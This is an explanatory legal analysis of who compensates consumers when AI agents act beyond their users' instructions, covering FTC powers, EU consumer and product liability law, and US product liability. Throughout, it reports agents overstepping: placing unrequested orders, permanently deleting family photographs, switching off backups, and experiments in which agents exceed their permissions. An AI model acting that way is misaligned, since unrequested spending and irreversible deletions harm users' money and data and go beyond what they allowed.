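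Five days after the speech, a senior FTC official said that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. According to Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*, the agency planned to demand information and compel testimony from executives, including those at METR, a group that evaluates AI models. An attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software, had made the matter more urgent. Zweifel-Keegan describes reports that the inquiry covers safety controls on agents and the handling of consumer data. The inquiry could produce useful evidence about overreach by agents, but small losses on purchases such as groceries don't seem to have prompted it.

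A separate FTC proposal could eventually help with disloyal purchases, where an agent favours a seller that has a deal with its builder. The proposal is a draft policy statement on AI systems that pursue undisclosed objectives their users wouldn't expect, and it is open for comment until 31 July 2026 (Inside Privacy). The draft is mainly about ideology, but its reasoning also seems to cover a hidden preference for a seller. Ferguson told lawmakers in April that he doesn't want the agency to go much further than its existing powers (Koenig, 2026, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*).

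The FTC's power to get money back has shrunk since the Amazon case. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the agency can't use the provision it had relied on for years to obtain refunds directly from a federal court. The FTC can still agree refunds in a settlement. Otherwise, it usually has to win an administrative case and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. An agent's mistaken purchase rarely seems to meet that standard. *FTC Oversight Hearing* (VanDruff and Cahill, 2026) reports that a senator credited the agency with returning $3.2 billion to consumers in a single year. The FTC therefore still has power, but a builder that refuses to settle is now in a stronger legal position than Amazon was.

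### European and British rules

The EU has its own general ban, in the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. A practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and is likely to make the average consumer take a decision about a transaction that they otherwise wouldn't. This test fits an agent's mistake awkwardly because Fowler never decided to buy the eggs, though he did decide to use Operator and to log in to his grocery accounts. If a promise to ask first persuaded him to do that, and the company had reason to know the promise was unreliable, the directive could apply to those decisions. National authorities can stop an unfair practice and impose fines. Member states must also give consumers harmed by it access to compensation and, where relevant, a price reduction or an end to the contract.

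The Digital Content Directive suits the problem better. It covers contracts for digital services, including many in which the consumer provides personal data instead of money, and requires the service to have the qualities a consumer may reasonably expect. The company's public statements count towards that expectation, so if the company has announced that its agent will ask before ordering, the agent should do so. To provide less than that, the company has to tell the consumer specifically that a particular feature falls short, and the consumer has to accept this expressly and separately. A general warning on a help page that the agent may misinterpret instructions is unlikely to be enough.

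The remedies apply to the service. The company must first fix the fault for free. If it doesn't, or if the fault is serious enough, the consumer can get a price reduction, or can end the contract unless the company shows that the fault was minor. Operator launched as part of a $200-a-month subscription, so even a 10% reduction for one month would be $20. Compensation for the unwanted eggs depends on national law.

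EU consumers also don't have to pay for goods that a trader sends without an order. That rule probably doesn't cover a purchase an AI agent makes unasked, because the shop did receive an order.

The European Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, aimed at manipulative design and other online practices, and scheduled its proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The Parliament and the Council would both have to agree on a text before it became law, and companies would then get time to comply, so it won't help anyone with an agent's purchase this year.

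In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has published guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents. Under the guidance, a business is responsible for what its agent tells customers and how it treats them, much as it would be for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent. The guidance is mostly for businesses whose agents deal with customers, for example to handle refunds. A company that sells agents to consumers is also a trader, and there is no obvious reason to hold it to a lower standard. Since April 2025 the CMA has been able to decide, without going to court, that a company has broken consumer law. It can fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and order it to compensate customers.

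### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known decision on whether a business is responsible for what its AI tells customers involved a few hundred dollars. In November 2022, after a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that Moffatt could buy a ticket and apply for the lower fare within 90 days. The chatbot linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

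Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body for small disputes. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had said. The tribunal understood this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which it called "a remarkable submission". In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), it found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and that a customer had no reason to check one part of the website against another. It awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

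The decision doesn't bind other courts, and people sometimes apply it too broadly. Moffatt won because the chatbot gave false information and Moffatt relied on it when buying a ticket. Fowler didn't buy anything in reliance on what Operator told him. Operator gave him the wrong total only after the purchase, so that error didn't cause the loss. The reasoning fits his case better if the false statement is OpenAI's promise that the agent would ask first. The tribunal's refusal to let a company treat its own software as a separate party applies more easily.

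It also helped that Moffatt could bring the claim online, without a lawyer, for C$125 in fees. Paying that makes sense to recover C$650, but not to recover $6.

### Two million users and six dollars each

Suppose an agent has 2 million users and, after an update, sometimes adds a paid delivery upgrade that nobody asked for. This happens once to 1% of users, or 20,000 people, and each loses $6, for a total of $120,000.

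Most people overcharged by a small amount will do nothing. Some won't notice an extra $6 on a grocery bill, and others will assume they clicked something. Those who notice must work out whether to complain to the shop, the bank or the company that built the agent. Someone who earns $20 an hour and spends half an hour on this has used time worth $10 to recover $6. Even when a company invites claims, few people make them. A letter from Tim Cook, reproduced in iClarified's *Apple Settles With Federal Trade Commission Regarding App Store In-App Purchases* (2014), mentions about 37,000 claims from parents, after Apple had emailed 28 million customers. Most of those customers presumably had nothing to claim, but it is hard to believe that only about one in 750 did.

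Small claims courts are meant for modest disputes, but an unrequested delivery upgrade is usually too small a loss to justify going to one. In California, filing even the smallest claim costs $30. The winner usually gets the fee back but isn't compensated for the time spent in court. Some state consumer laws make small claims more worthwhile by setting a minimum award. New York's law lets a deceived consumer recover $50 if the actual loss was less, and a court can add legal fees. A determined person might file a claim for that amount, but few people will do so over a delivery upgrade.

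A class action combines the claims, so one lawyer can represent all 20,000 people. Judge Richard Posner gave the classic justification in 2004, writing that "only a lunatic or a fanatic sues for $30". Parents brought a class action over Apple's in-app charges, which Apple settled before the FTC's case ended, according to Ad Law Access' *Apple to Pay at Least $32.5 Million in Refunds* (2014). Ryan Clarkson, a lawyer whose firm sues AI companies, says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that firms like his can act almost as private attorneys general. But they choose cases that pay. Lawyers who took a third of $120,000 would get $40,000, which wouldn't cover the experts needed to explain what the software did. Many online terms also rule out class actions.

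In the EU, the Representative Actions Directive lets approved consumer organisations seek refunds for large groups of people without each person suing. These organisations can enforce both directives described above, but someone still has to fund the case. In the UK, opt-out collective actions, which include everyone affected unless they leave, are available only for competition claims.

In mass arbitration, a law firm files thousands of individual claims at once under the company's own arbitration clause. The fees put pressure on the company. If 2,000 of the affected users filed, and the company had to pay an assumed $500 to open each case, it would owe $1 million in fees before anyone considered whether it owed the users $12,000. Amazon dropped its arbitration clause for customers in 2021, after facing about 75,000 demands over its Echo speakers. The tactic can make a company take small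 claims seriously, but the amount it has to pay depends on the fee schedule and how many clients the law firm recruits, and has little relation to the harm. A company may also settle a weak claim because fighting it costs more.

Refunds that a regulator orders or negotiates require the least effort from consumers, but they can be slow. The FTC alleged that confusing buttons in Fortnite had led players to buy things with a single press, and the game's maker, Epic Games, agreed in a settlement package announced in December 2022 to pay $245 million for refunds. The first payments went out two years later. By June 2025 players had received about $198 million, according to Fortune, and the FTC had reopened the claims process for people who hadn't applied.

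The builder could do much better by crediting people for the $6 upgrades automatically. It has the logs, so it can find every order in which the agent added an upgrade without a recorded request or confirmation. A few users who were happy with faster delivery would get $6 they didn't deserve, but that seems better than making the other 20,000 fill in a form.

### The case for regulation when nobody sues

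The economist Steven Shavell explained in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) why lawsuits alone can fail to prevent harms like these. The threat of paying for harm gives a company a reason to prevent it, but if most victims never sue, the company expects to pay for only a fraction of the harm and will spend too little on prevention. A regulator can avoid this by setting a safety requirement that applies whether or not anyone complains.

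In the $6 example, suppose that one affected user in 20 gets their money back. The company pays 1,000 people $6 each, or $6,000 in total. A reliable confirmation step would have cost $50,000 and prevented the whole $120,000 loss, so it was worth building, but the company saved $44,000 by leaving it out. Making each successful claimant's award 20 times larger, or $120, would restore the incentive to build the step, because the company would expect to pay the full $120,000. New York's $50 minimum also raises the award, but the company would still pay only $50,000.

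Companies have other reasons to fix such faults, mainly that annoyed customers leave. Wright relied on this in the Apple case, and Ramirez and Brill replied that people can't easily switch phones. Switching agents is easier, but customers won't leave over the $6 unless they notice it.

Shavell thought liability was better than regulation in some cases. A company usually knows more than a regulator about its own risks and the cost of reducing them, and liability avoids the expense of regulating companies that cause no harm. Agents complicate the first point, because even their builders can't predict exactly what they will do, and an outsider writing detailed rules would know even less. A simple requirement to get consent before spending money needs much less technical knowledge, and the FTC has been applying one to app stores since 2014. Regulators would find it much harder to decide which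 file changes need approval.

A regulator might not pursue the case either. The $120,000 loss is about 1/270 of Apple's minimum refund, and an agency with limited staff will usually have something bigger to investigate. Even if the same fault affected 1% of users every month, the annual loss would be $1.44 million, which is still small by the FTC's standards. The agency would also have to find out about the fault. It learns about many problems from complaints, and people don't generally complain about losing $6.

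## Product liability in the European Union

If an AI agent deletes someone's family photographs, that person may be able to claim compensation in the EU from the company that built the agent, without proving that the company was careless. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a directive from 1985, imposes strict liability on companies whose defective products injure people, damage their property or destroy their private data.

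### Where and when the new rules apply

The directive covers products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. The original text read "after 9 December", which left out products that reach the market on the 9th, because the 1985 rules apply only to products from before that date. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May.

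Each of the 27 member states also had to transpose the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. In late summer that year, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm update, listed only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. Another 12 states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and the firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

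Germany's parliament passed its new product liability law in October, and it applies from 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria finished consulting on a draft on 12 November, but its government hadn't sent a bill to parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a bill on 19 November, but its proposed start date is 1 January 2027 (Riksdag, 2026, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*).

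These delays affect consumers because they generally can't enforce a directive directly against a company. Courts must read existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can. Someone who loses money because of a delay may have a claim against the state, though few people would sue their government over €400.

Agent versions that were already on sale before the 9 December start date stay under the 1985 rules. These include the version of Cowork that Anthropic launched in January 2026. The 1985 rules don't mention software, lawyers disagreed about whether an app counted as a product, and lost data wasn't on the list of losses. Someone whose photographs disappeared because of that version would probably have no product liability claim. The headline of *Wist een software-update je foto's?* (2026), from the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen, is therefore too simple in stating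 that people can hold the maker responsible from 9 December if an update wipes their photos.

An update can bring an older agent under the new rules if it is a "substantial modification". Where product safety law sets no threshold of its own, an update qualifies if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment didn't foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the existing one or increases the risk. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) states in its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, that a substantially modified product counts as newly supplied on the date of the modification. This also applies when an AI system modifies itself through continuous learning.

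A security patch wouldn't bring an older agent under the new rules, but an update that lets a chat assistant delete files for the first time probably would. Replacing an agent's model is harder to classify, because the builder may have written in its first risk assessment that it expected to change models regularly. A builder could use such a statement to try to keep an agent under the old rules for years. A vague line about future models shouldn't count as foreseeing a particular danger, but no court has yet had to decide this.

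It is also unclear whether the new rules cover new customers of an old agent. The directive applies according to when a company first makes "a product" available in the EU. For kettles, EU product law applies this test to each individual kettle, not to the design. The new rules would cover someone who signs up in 2027 for an agent launched in 2026 if courts treat each subscription like an individual kettle, but not if they go by the software version.

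### Who counts as the manufacturer

Software is a product under the directive whether it runs on the customer's computer or on the company's servers, and whether or not the customer pays. Information isn't a product, so if a chatbot suggests a command that wipes a folder and the user runs it, the company can argue that it supplied only information. That argument is much weaker if an agent runs the command itself.

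The product builder is the manufacturer. A company that puts its own brand on an agent somebody else built also counts as a manufacturer. If a separate company trained the model, that developer is the manufacturer of a component and is also liable if the builder integrated the model and the model made the agent defective. This applies even if the model runs on the developer's servers, because the directive treats a digital service as a component if the product needs it to work.

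The builder's responsibility for a connected tool depends on how the builder presents it. The builder is responsible for a cloud drive that comes as part of the agent, even if another company runs it, but not for a drive that the user connects if the builder only made the connection possible or recommended the brand.

Free and open-source software falls outside the directive when people supply it without a commercial purpose. If a company builds such software into a commercial agent, the company, not the volunteers who wrote it, is liable for defects in that software. Supplying software in exchange for personal data usually counts as commercial.

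OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, so a European claimant may prefer to sue a company in the EU. The directive lets the claimant sue the company that imported the product into the EU or the manufacturer's authorised representative there, as well as the manufacturer. Large AI companies often serve European customers through an Irish subsidiary, which may well count as the importer.

Any individual who suffers the damage can claim, even if they aren't the customer and have no contract. The photographs in the Davidov case were on his wife's computer, and under these rules she could have claimed for them even though he gave Cowork the task.

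### What makes an agent defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people have a right to expect, or that the law requires. Judges look at what the public at large can expect rather than what one customer hoped for. They must consider all the circumstances, including how the company presented the product, how people would foreseeably use it, what else they would connect to it, and how any ability to keep learning affects its safety.

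Advertising an agent as something to leave running alone counts against its builder, because a product's presentation is a factor in deciding whether it is defective. Foreseeable use includes some careless use, and the recitals give the example of a machine operator whose concentration lapses. Giving a desktop-tidying agent a folder containing family photographs isn't careless, since desktops often contain such folders. A warning can't make an unsafe product safe, so Anthropic's notice that Cowork could delete local files wouldn't be enough on its own.

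Under a separate recital on learning, a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product with "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" and that behaviour causes harm. Most consumer agents don't retrain themselves during use, but many keep notes about the user and act on them later. An agent that has noted "prefers old files gone" may delete more in June than it did in January. The manufacturer can't defend itself by arguing that nobody programmed the June behaviour.

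If the builder later adds a prompt before permanent deletions, it becomes harder to argue that such a prompt was impractical, but the change alone doesn't prove that the earlier version was defective.

A more basic objection is that overreach isn't a safety problem. The recitals separate safety from fitness for use, and a builder can say that an agent that does more than its user asked is unfit rather than unsafe. People have always regarded a word processor that mangles documents as a poor product, not a dangerous one. If every unwanted edit made software defective, product liability would become a guarantee that software does what the customer wanted, which the Digital Content Directive already covers. The builder can also point out that the recital on defects mentions people's health and property but not data.

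The directive lists destroyed data among the losses that companies must compensate, which is a problem for this objection. People can claim for lost data only if the product was defective, meaning unsafe, so safety has to include the safety of their files. Otherwise the rule on data would apply to little besides battery fires and hacked devices.

The claimant has the better argument when an agent permanently deletes files. People know that agents misread instructions, but they can still expect an agent to put files in the Trash, where a mistake is easy to undo. Renaming 200 files is annoying but rarely causes a loss that the directive covers, so a court usually won't need to decide whether it was unsafe.

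The hardest cases are changes that look harmless when the agent makes them. Suppose a user asks an agent to speed up a slow laptop, and it also switches off the photo backup. Nothing is lost at first, but two months later the drive fails and the photos are gone. The builder would say that changing a setting isn't hazardous and that the drive caused the loss. But people keep backups in case a drive fails, and the agent switched this one off without asking. A court that considers what a change can lead to, and how easily the user could notice and reverse it, has good reason to call the agent's action unsafe.

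A builder may also argue that its agent makes an unrequested change only once in 10,000 tasks. A kettle that exploded once in 10,000 uses would last about seven years on average in a household that boiled it four times a day, and nobody would accept that. But courts might tolerate a higher rate for lost files than for burns. Under the recitals, a court can also find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proved defective. Everyone on the same version of an agent runs much the same software, so one customer's successful claim could help the others, unless the builder persuades the court that a single failure doesn't prove the whole version defective. Nicolas expects that the first judgments will have to settle when a software error leads to liability.

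### Evidence and presumptions

The claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. This can be hard without the builder's records. Maya, for example, had no way to get the builder's logs after her agent cancelled the gym class. Under Article 9, a claimant who has started a court case and presented enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If an agent deleted photographs, that evidence could include the record of the agent's actions, the model version, the prompts the agent displayed, and the builder's tests for unwanted deletions.

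Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and judges can protect trade secrets. They can also require the company to compile new documents and present them in an understandable form. According to Reed Smith, Belgium's government has acknowledged that this requirement goes beyond the country's existing rules. The company can also request evidence from the claimant if it shows a need for it. For example, someone claiming for private photographs would probably be asked what else was in the folder.

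A court will presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The company fails to disclose evidence that it has to disclose.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage. A missing log counts if the law requires one.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or foreseeable use. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes.

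If the claimant has established the defect and the damage is typical of that kind of defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage.

An agent that erases 15,000 photographs when asked to organise a desktop closely resembles the exploding bottle. The comparison is weaker if the user said "delete whatever I don't need", because the builder can then argue that the agent worked properly but guessed wrong about what the user needed.

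The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove, even after disclosure. The recitals give machine learning as an example of such complexity, and say the claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works or why its workings make the case hard to prove. This could spare claimants the hundreds of reruns it can take to reproduce a rare fault. They would still need some evidence that a defect is likely, such as a log of the deletion command or reports from other users.

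Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", and it is uncertain whether the directive allows that. The company can rebut a presumption in every member state, for example by showing that the user's own backup program deleted the files.

### Defences and control through updates

A manufacturer of ordinary goods can escape liability by proving that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. Builders of agents mostly can't use this defence, because it doesn't cover defects that come from software, an update, a connected digital service or the lack of a necessary safety update, as long as these are within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer that can supply updates has that control, and nearly every consumer agent gets its updates from its builder. If a new model causes an agent to start emptying folders,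 the builder can't escape liability by proving that the agent didn't do this when it was first sold.

The directive doesn't oblige companies to keep updating their products, but a builder that knows its agent sometimes bypasses the Trash may still be liable for not supplying an update to fix it.

Another defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, so a builder can't rely on the ignorance of its own staff. By the middle of 2026, Qu and colleagues had described agents that exceed their permissions in experiments, and several developers had described such agents in system cards. The defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, not whether anyone could have predicted a particular deletion, and testers can find a tendency to delete files without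 asking. Member states may remove this defence. Finland doesn't allow it, while Germany keeps it for everything except genetic engineering products.

The model developer, as the maker of a component, isn't liable if it proves that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the builder's instructions. To support this defence, it could compare its model's behaviour across products, as in the experiment where GLM-5 overstepped far more often inside OpenHands than inside Claude Code. If its model behaves well in most products and badly in one, the design of that product is a plausible cause.

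A court can reduce the award if the claimant was also at fault, but the builder cannot use its terms to exclude or limit its liability to the claimant. The claimant has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The right to sue normally ends 10 years after the product went on the market, whatever the claimant knew.

### The losses that count

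Claimants can recover only for the kinds of damage on the directive's list.

| Type of loss | Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Injury | Death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | |
| Property | Damage or destruction, including of property used partly for work | The defective product itself; a product damaged by its own defective component; property used only for work |
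| Data | Destruction or corruption of private data | Data used for work, even partly |
| Money | Financial loss that follows from covered damage | Pure economic loss |

The directive excludes property used "exclusively" for professional purposes, but its rule on data omits that word, so any professional use excludes the data. A laptop that its owner uses for work on weekdays and for films at the weekend is therefore covered, while a contact list used for both work and private life isn't. According to the recitals, the stricter rule for data is meant to prevent an excessive number of lawsuits.

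If the damage is on the list, the claimant can recover all the resulting financial loss, including the cost of recovering or restoring data. Compensation for non-material loss, such as distress, depends on national law. There is no minimum for property damage, although some commentaries still describe one. The 1985 directive had a €500 threshold, and Januschewsky lists its removal among the changes. Inside Privacy also describes "property damage of any amount" as recoverable.

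### Deleted photographs, three ways

Lena, who lives in Hamburg, asks an agent to organise her desktop. The builder launched the agent in January 2027, so the new German law applies. The agent permanently deletes a folder of 15,000 family photographs, and a court finds that the agent was defective.

In the first version, Lena has a free backup and restores everything in an evening, so she probably gets no compensation. The agent destroyed her data, but the recitals give having a backup as an example of when that may cause no financial loss. She could ask for payment for her evening, though German law rarely compensates people for lost free time. Davidov would have been in much the same position, because he recovered his photographs through iCloud.

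In the second version there is no backup, and a specialist recovers the photographs for €400, all of which Lena can claim. If the specialist recovers only 12,000 pictures, she can still claim the fee, but the missing 3,000 are harder to claim for because family photographs have almost no market value and her loss is mostly sentimental. German law generally compensates non-material loss only in limited cases such as bodily injury, while French law is more generous. Perversely, if the specialist had been unable to recover any photographs and had charged nothing, Lena might have almost nothing to claim.

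In the third version, Lena sometimes photographs weddings for money, and 600 of the 15,000 pictures are from those jobs. She can't claim for the 600, because she used them for work. The builder might also argue that the whole folder is one body of data used partly for work, which would defeat the entire claim. The definition of data, which comes from another EU law, does include compilations. Still, judging each file separately fits the purpose of the rule better, and it would be harsh to deny Lena compensation for pictures of her children because she kept wedding pictures in the same folder.

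Even then, somebody has to divide the €400. A split by number of files would give her €384, but she can fairly ask for the full €400 if the specialist charges by the drive, since recovering only the family pictures would have cost the same.

Lena might try to avoid the data rule by arguing that the agent damaged her hard drive, which is property she uses only partly for work. A court would probably reject this argument because the drive still works, and the separate rule for data would have little effect if wiping files counted as damaging the drive. If the agent had ruined the laptop itself, she could claim for that even though she also uses it for wedding jobs.

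### Why the eggs fall outside

If Fowler had lived in Hamburg, he would have had no claim under this directive for the egg purchase, even with an agent launched in 2027. The agent spent his money but didn't injure him, break anything he owned or destroy his data. His loss was purely economic, and under the recitals that doesn't trigger liability on its own. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), an article about companies that sell AI agents, also explains that a company selling an agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money.

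Whether the directive covers a loss does not depend on the size of the loss or on how serious the agent's mistake looked. The directive covers Lena's €400 but not Heyneman's 24,000-franc sponsorship or the eggs. If the wrong date on Operator's medication reminder had made someone miss a dose and fall ill, that person could have had a claim for the injury, including lost earnings.

Financial loss is recoverable when it results from covered damage. Suppose an agent deletes the only copy of a private receipt, and the user can no longer claim a €200 refund on a washing machine. The loss results from the destruction of data, so the €200 is recoverable in principle. If the agent had cancelled the refund request instead, the user would have lost the same €200 but would have no claim under the directive. This difference is hard to defend as fair. The usual justification is that financial losses can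 spread almost without limit and that contract law handles them better. The directive still allows contract and negligence claims under national law.

### Who pays in the end

When both the builder and the model developer are liable, Lena can claim the full €400 from either one. Lawyers call this joint and several liability. She doesn't have to work out how much of the deletion was due to the model, and she still gets paid if one company is insolvent. The builder can't reduce what it owes her by showing that another company, such as a cloud storage provider, also contributed to the loss.

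The company that pays can use its right of recourse against the other. National law determines the shares. If a court attributed 70% of the damage to the model and 30% to the framework, a builder that had paid Lena €400 could recover €280 from the developer. A company would not pursue a claim for €280, but it might if the same fault had deleted 10,000 people's photographs.

Under the directive, a builder loses its right of recourse against the maker of a defective software component if the maker was a micro or small enterprise when it put the component on the market and the builder agreed in the contract to give up its claim. Micro and small enterprises are broadly those with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets. The size test includes partner and linked companies, so a tiny subsidiary of a large group doesn't qualify.

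Small companies remain liable to consumers under this rule. If a five-person firm wrote the file-handling tool that deleted Lena's photographs, and the tool was defective, she can still claim compensation from that firm. The agreement affects only what the builder can recover from the firm afterwards. It is unlikely to protect the developer of a leading AI model, because such a developer will be far too large to qualify.

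### The withdrawn directive and the AI Act

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault, but in 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal. The law would have given claimants access to evidence about high-risk AI systems. It would also have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a company's fault had caused what its AI system did or failed to do.

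That could have helped people who had lost money, in countries where negligence law compensates pure economic loss. But it wouldn't have helped Fowler much. He would still have had to prove that OpenAI was at fault. And because a shopping agent isn't normally high-risk, he would have got the presumption only if the court found causation excessively difficult to prove. In his case it is easy to prove, since nobody disputes that Operator placed the order.

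In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps that the withdrawal left and the case for a new attempt at AI liability rules. The European Parliament's centrist groups disagree about whether to bring such rules back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems but doesn't itself give people a right to compensation. It can still help a claimant, because breaking one of its mandatory safety requirements can lead a court to presume that the product was defective. However, most of those requirements apply to high-risk systems, and an agent that tidies a desktop normally isn't one.

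The Act also places duties on "deployers", meaning anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional activity. Someone organising family photographs is therefore not a deployer, so a builder can't blame them for breaching a deployer's duties. Lena would be a deployer if she used the same agent to sort her wedding clients' pictures.

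## Product liability and negligence in the United States

If Lena lived in San Francisco instead of Hamburg, a court would have to decide whether the agent that deleted her photographs was a product. She could rely on strict liability if it was, but would have to prove that the builder had been careless if it was a service. The EU directive counts software as a product, but no US federal statute does. American liability law is mostly state law, much of it made by judges, and two courts in the same state can disagree.

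### Whether an agent is a product

Courts often start from the Restatements of Torts, which summarise case law as the Restatement of Agency does. The second, from 1965, gives cars, water heaters and chairs as examples of products. The third, from 1998, defines a product as tangible personal property that a business distributes for use or consumption. Other things, such as electricity, can count if people distribute and use them in a similar enough way. Software is intangible, and according to McWaters and Stubblefield (2026), the prevailing theory is that it isn't a product.

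Courts have also refused to impose strict liability for ideas. When a mother claimed that a video game had inspired a player to stab her son, a court held that the game wasn't a product because the harm came from what it expressed. In 2022 a Florida court used the same distinction to hold that Lyft's app was a product, because a person hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the way the app worked had distracted the driver.

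That distinction also decided *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the best-known AI case. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide after months of talking to chatbots that play characters on the app Character.AI. In its *Order* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about ideas its characters expressed. The court was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so it assumed that Garcia's allegations were true and considered only whether they could support a claim. Most related rulings also came before anyone had tested the evidence.

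| Case | Did the court find a product? | Type of ruling |
|---|---|---|
| *Brookes v. Lyft*, Florida, 2022 | Yes | Summary judgment |
| Social media addiction cases, federal court, 2023 | Possibly, for some features | Motion to dismiss |
| Social media addiction cases, California court | No | Demurrer (California's version of a motion to dismiss) |
| *Neville v. Snap*, California | Left open | Demurrer |
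| *Garcia*, federal court in Florida, 2025 | Yes, for claims about design | Motion to dismiss |

Character.AI agreed to settle *Garcia* in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed the decision (McGuireWoods, *Can Social Media or AI Be a Defective Product?*, 2026). By August no US appeal court had decided whether a chatbot's answer is a product, according to scenarica, in *the warning label*, a commentary newsletter. The next important ruling may come from San Francisco, where a court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in February. OpenAI describes ChatGPT in its filings as a "software-based service" (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). In May Google asked a court to dismiss another suit over a suicide, arguing that chatbots' changing outputs aren't suitable for product liability (Mealey's, *Product Liability,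 UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*, 2026). Google lost a ruling over its Bard chatbot in Delaware in July, but that case is about defamation (Claims Journal, 2026).

Lena's claim avoids one difficulty in the chatbot cases because it concerns lost files rather than ideas. The agent ran a command and her files disappeared. The builder would have to argue that tidying a desktop is a service, like a cleaner's work, rather than a product. Courts applying California law have disagreed about a similar argument from Uber. Two California courts decided that the Uber app's main purpose was to provide transport, while a federal court called the app a product.

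The better view is that an agent is a product. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, an essay on California law, argues that services usually involve human judgment and a direct relationship with the customer, while an app maker distributes the same software to everyone. A desktop agent fits the second description, since nobody at the builder looked at Lena's folders and decided what to delete. But a California state court ruled that social media platforms aren't products, so Lena's lawyer should claim negligence as well.

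### Design defects

Under the consumer-expectations test, one of California's two tests for a defective design, the claimant must show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the parents in *Raine v. OpenAI*, another suicide case, make this argument about ChatGPT. The test is close to the EU's, and Lena could make the same argument about the Trash. But since *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), California courts have limited the test to cases that jurors can judge from everyday experience. Jurors know what a Trash folder is for, but they would probably need experts to decide how often an agent can misunderstand "organise" and still be safe.

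The other test, which most states call the risk-utility test, weighs the design's risks against its benefits, including whether a safer alternative was feasible and what it would have cost. Many states require the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design. In California, however, once claimants show that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, a rule that dates from *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978).

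Lena can point to an agent that moves files to the Trash or asks before deleting anything permanently. Frankfurt Kurnit likewise expects claimants to argue that an agent lacked guardrails, human approval for high-stakes actions, or testing against foreseeable misuse.

This test may be hard to apply to generative AI. National Law Review quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that nobody knows at a precise level why such a system makes the choices it does. If no engineer programmed the mistake, it is hard to say which part of the design should have been different. That is a serious problem for a claim that the developer should have trained the model differently, but it matters much less for a claim about the agent framework, where ordinary code determines what a delete command does. If the framework could have moved Lena's photographs to the Trash, she doesn't have to explain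 why the model issued the command to delete them.

McGuireWoods also warns that a safer design may simply be less effective. An agent that moves files to the Trash instead of permanently deleting them tidies a desktop equally well, although it frees no disk space until someone empties the Trash. But an agent that asks before renaming each file would hardly be worth using. The alternative-design requirement is therefore much easier to meet in claims about permanent deletion than in claims about every unrequested edit.

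If a developer improves its agent after a loss, federal courts don't allow the improvement as proof that the earlier version was defective, though they can admit it if the developer disputes that a safer design was feasible. California state courts do admit such evidence in strict liability cases. Scenarica argues that when a developer publishes better safety scores for a new version, it proves that a safer design was feasible, but the improvement may not have been possible when the older version came out.

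Strict liability also covers manufacturing defects, where one unit departs from the intended design, such as a car with a missing bolt. This category is an awkward fit for an agent that behaves differently on two identical requests, since every customer has the same software. Lena could argue that the builder intended the agent to ask first and that in her case it didn't. A court would more likely treat the agent's failure to ask reliably as part of the design and consider how often it happens.

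### Warnings and reasonable care

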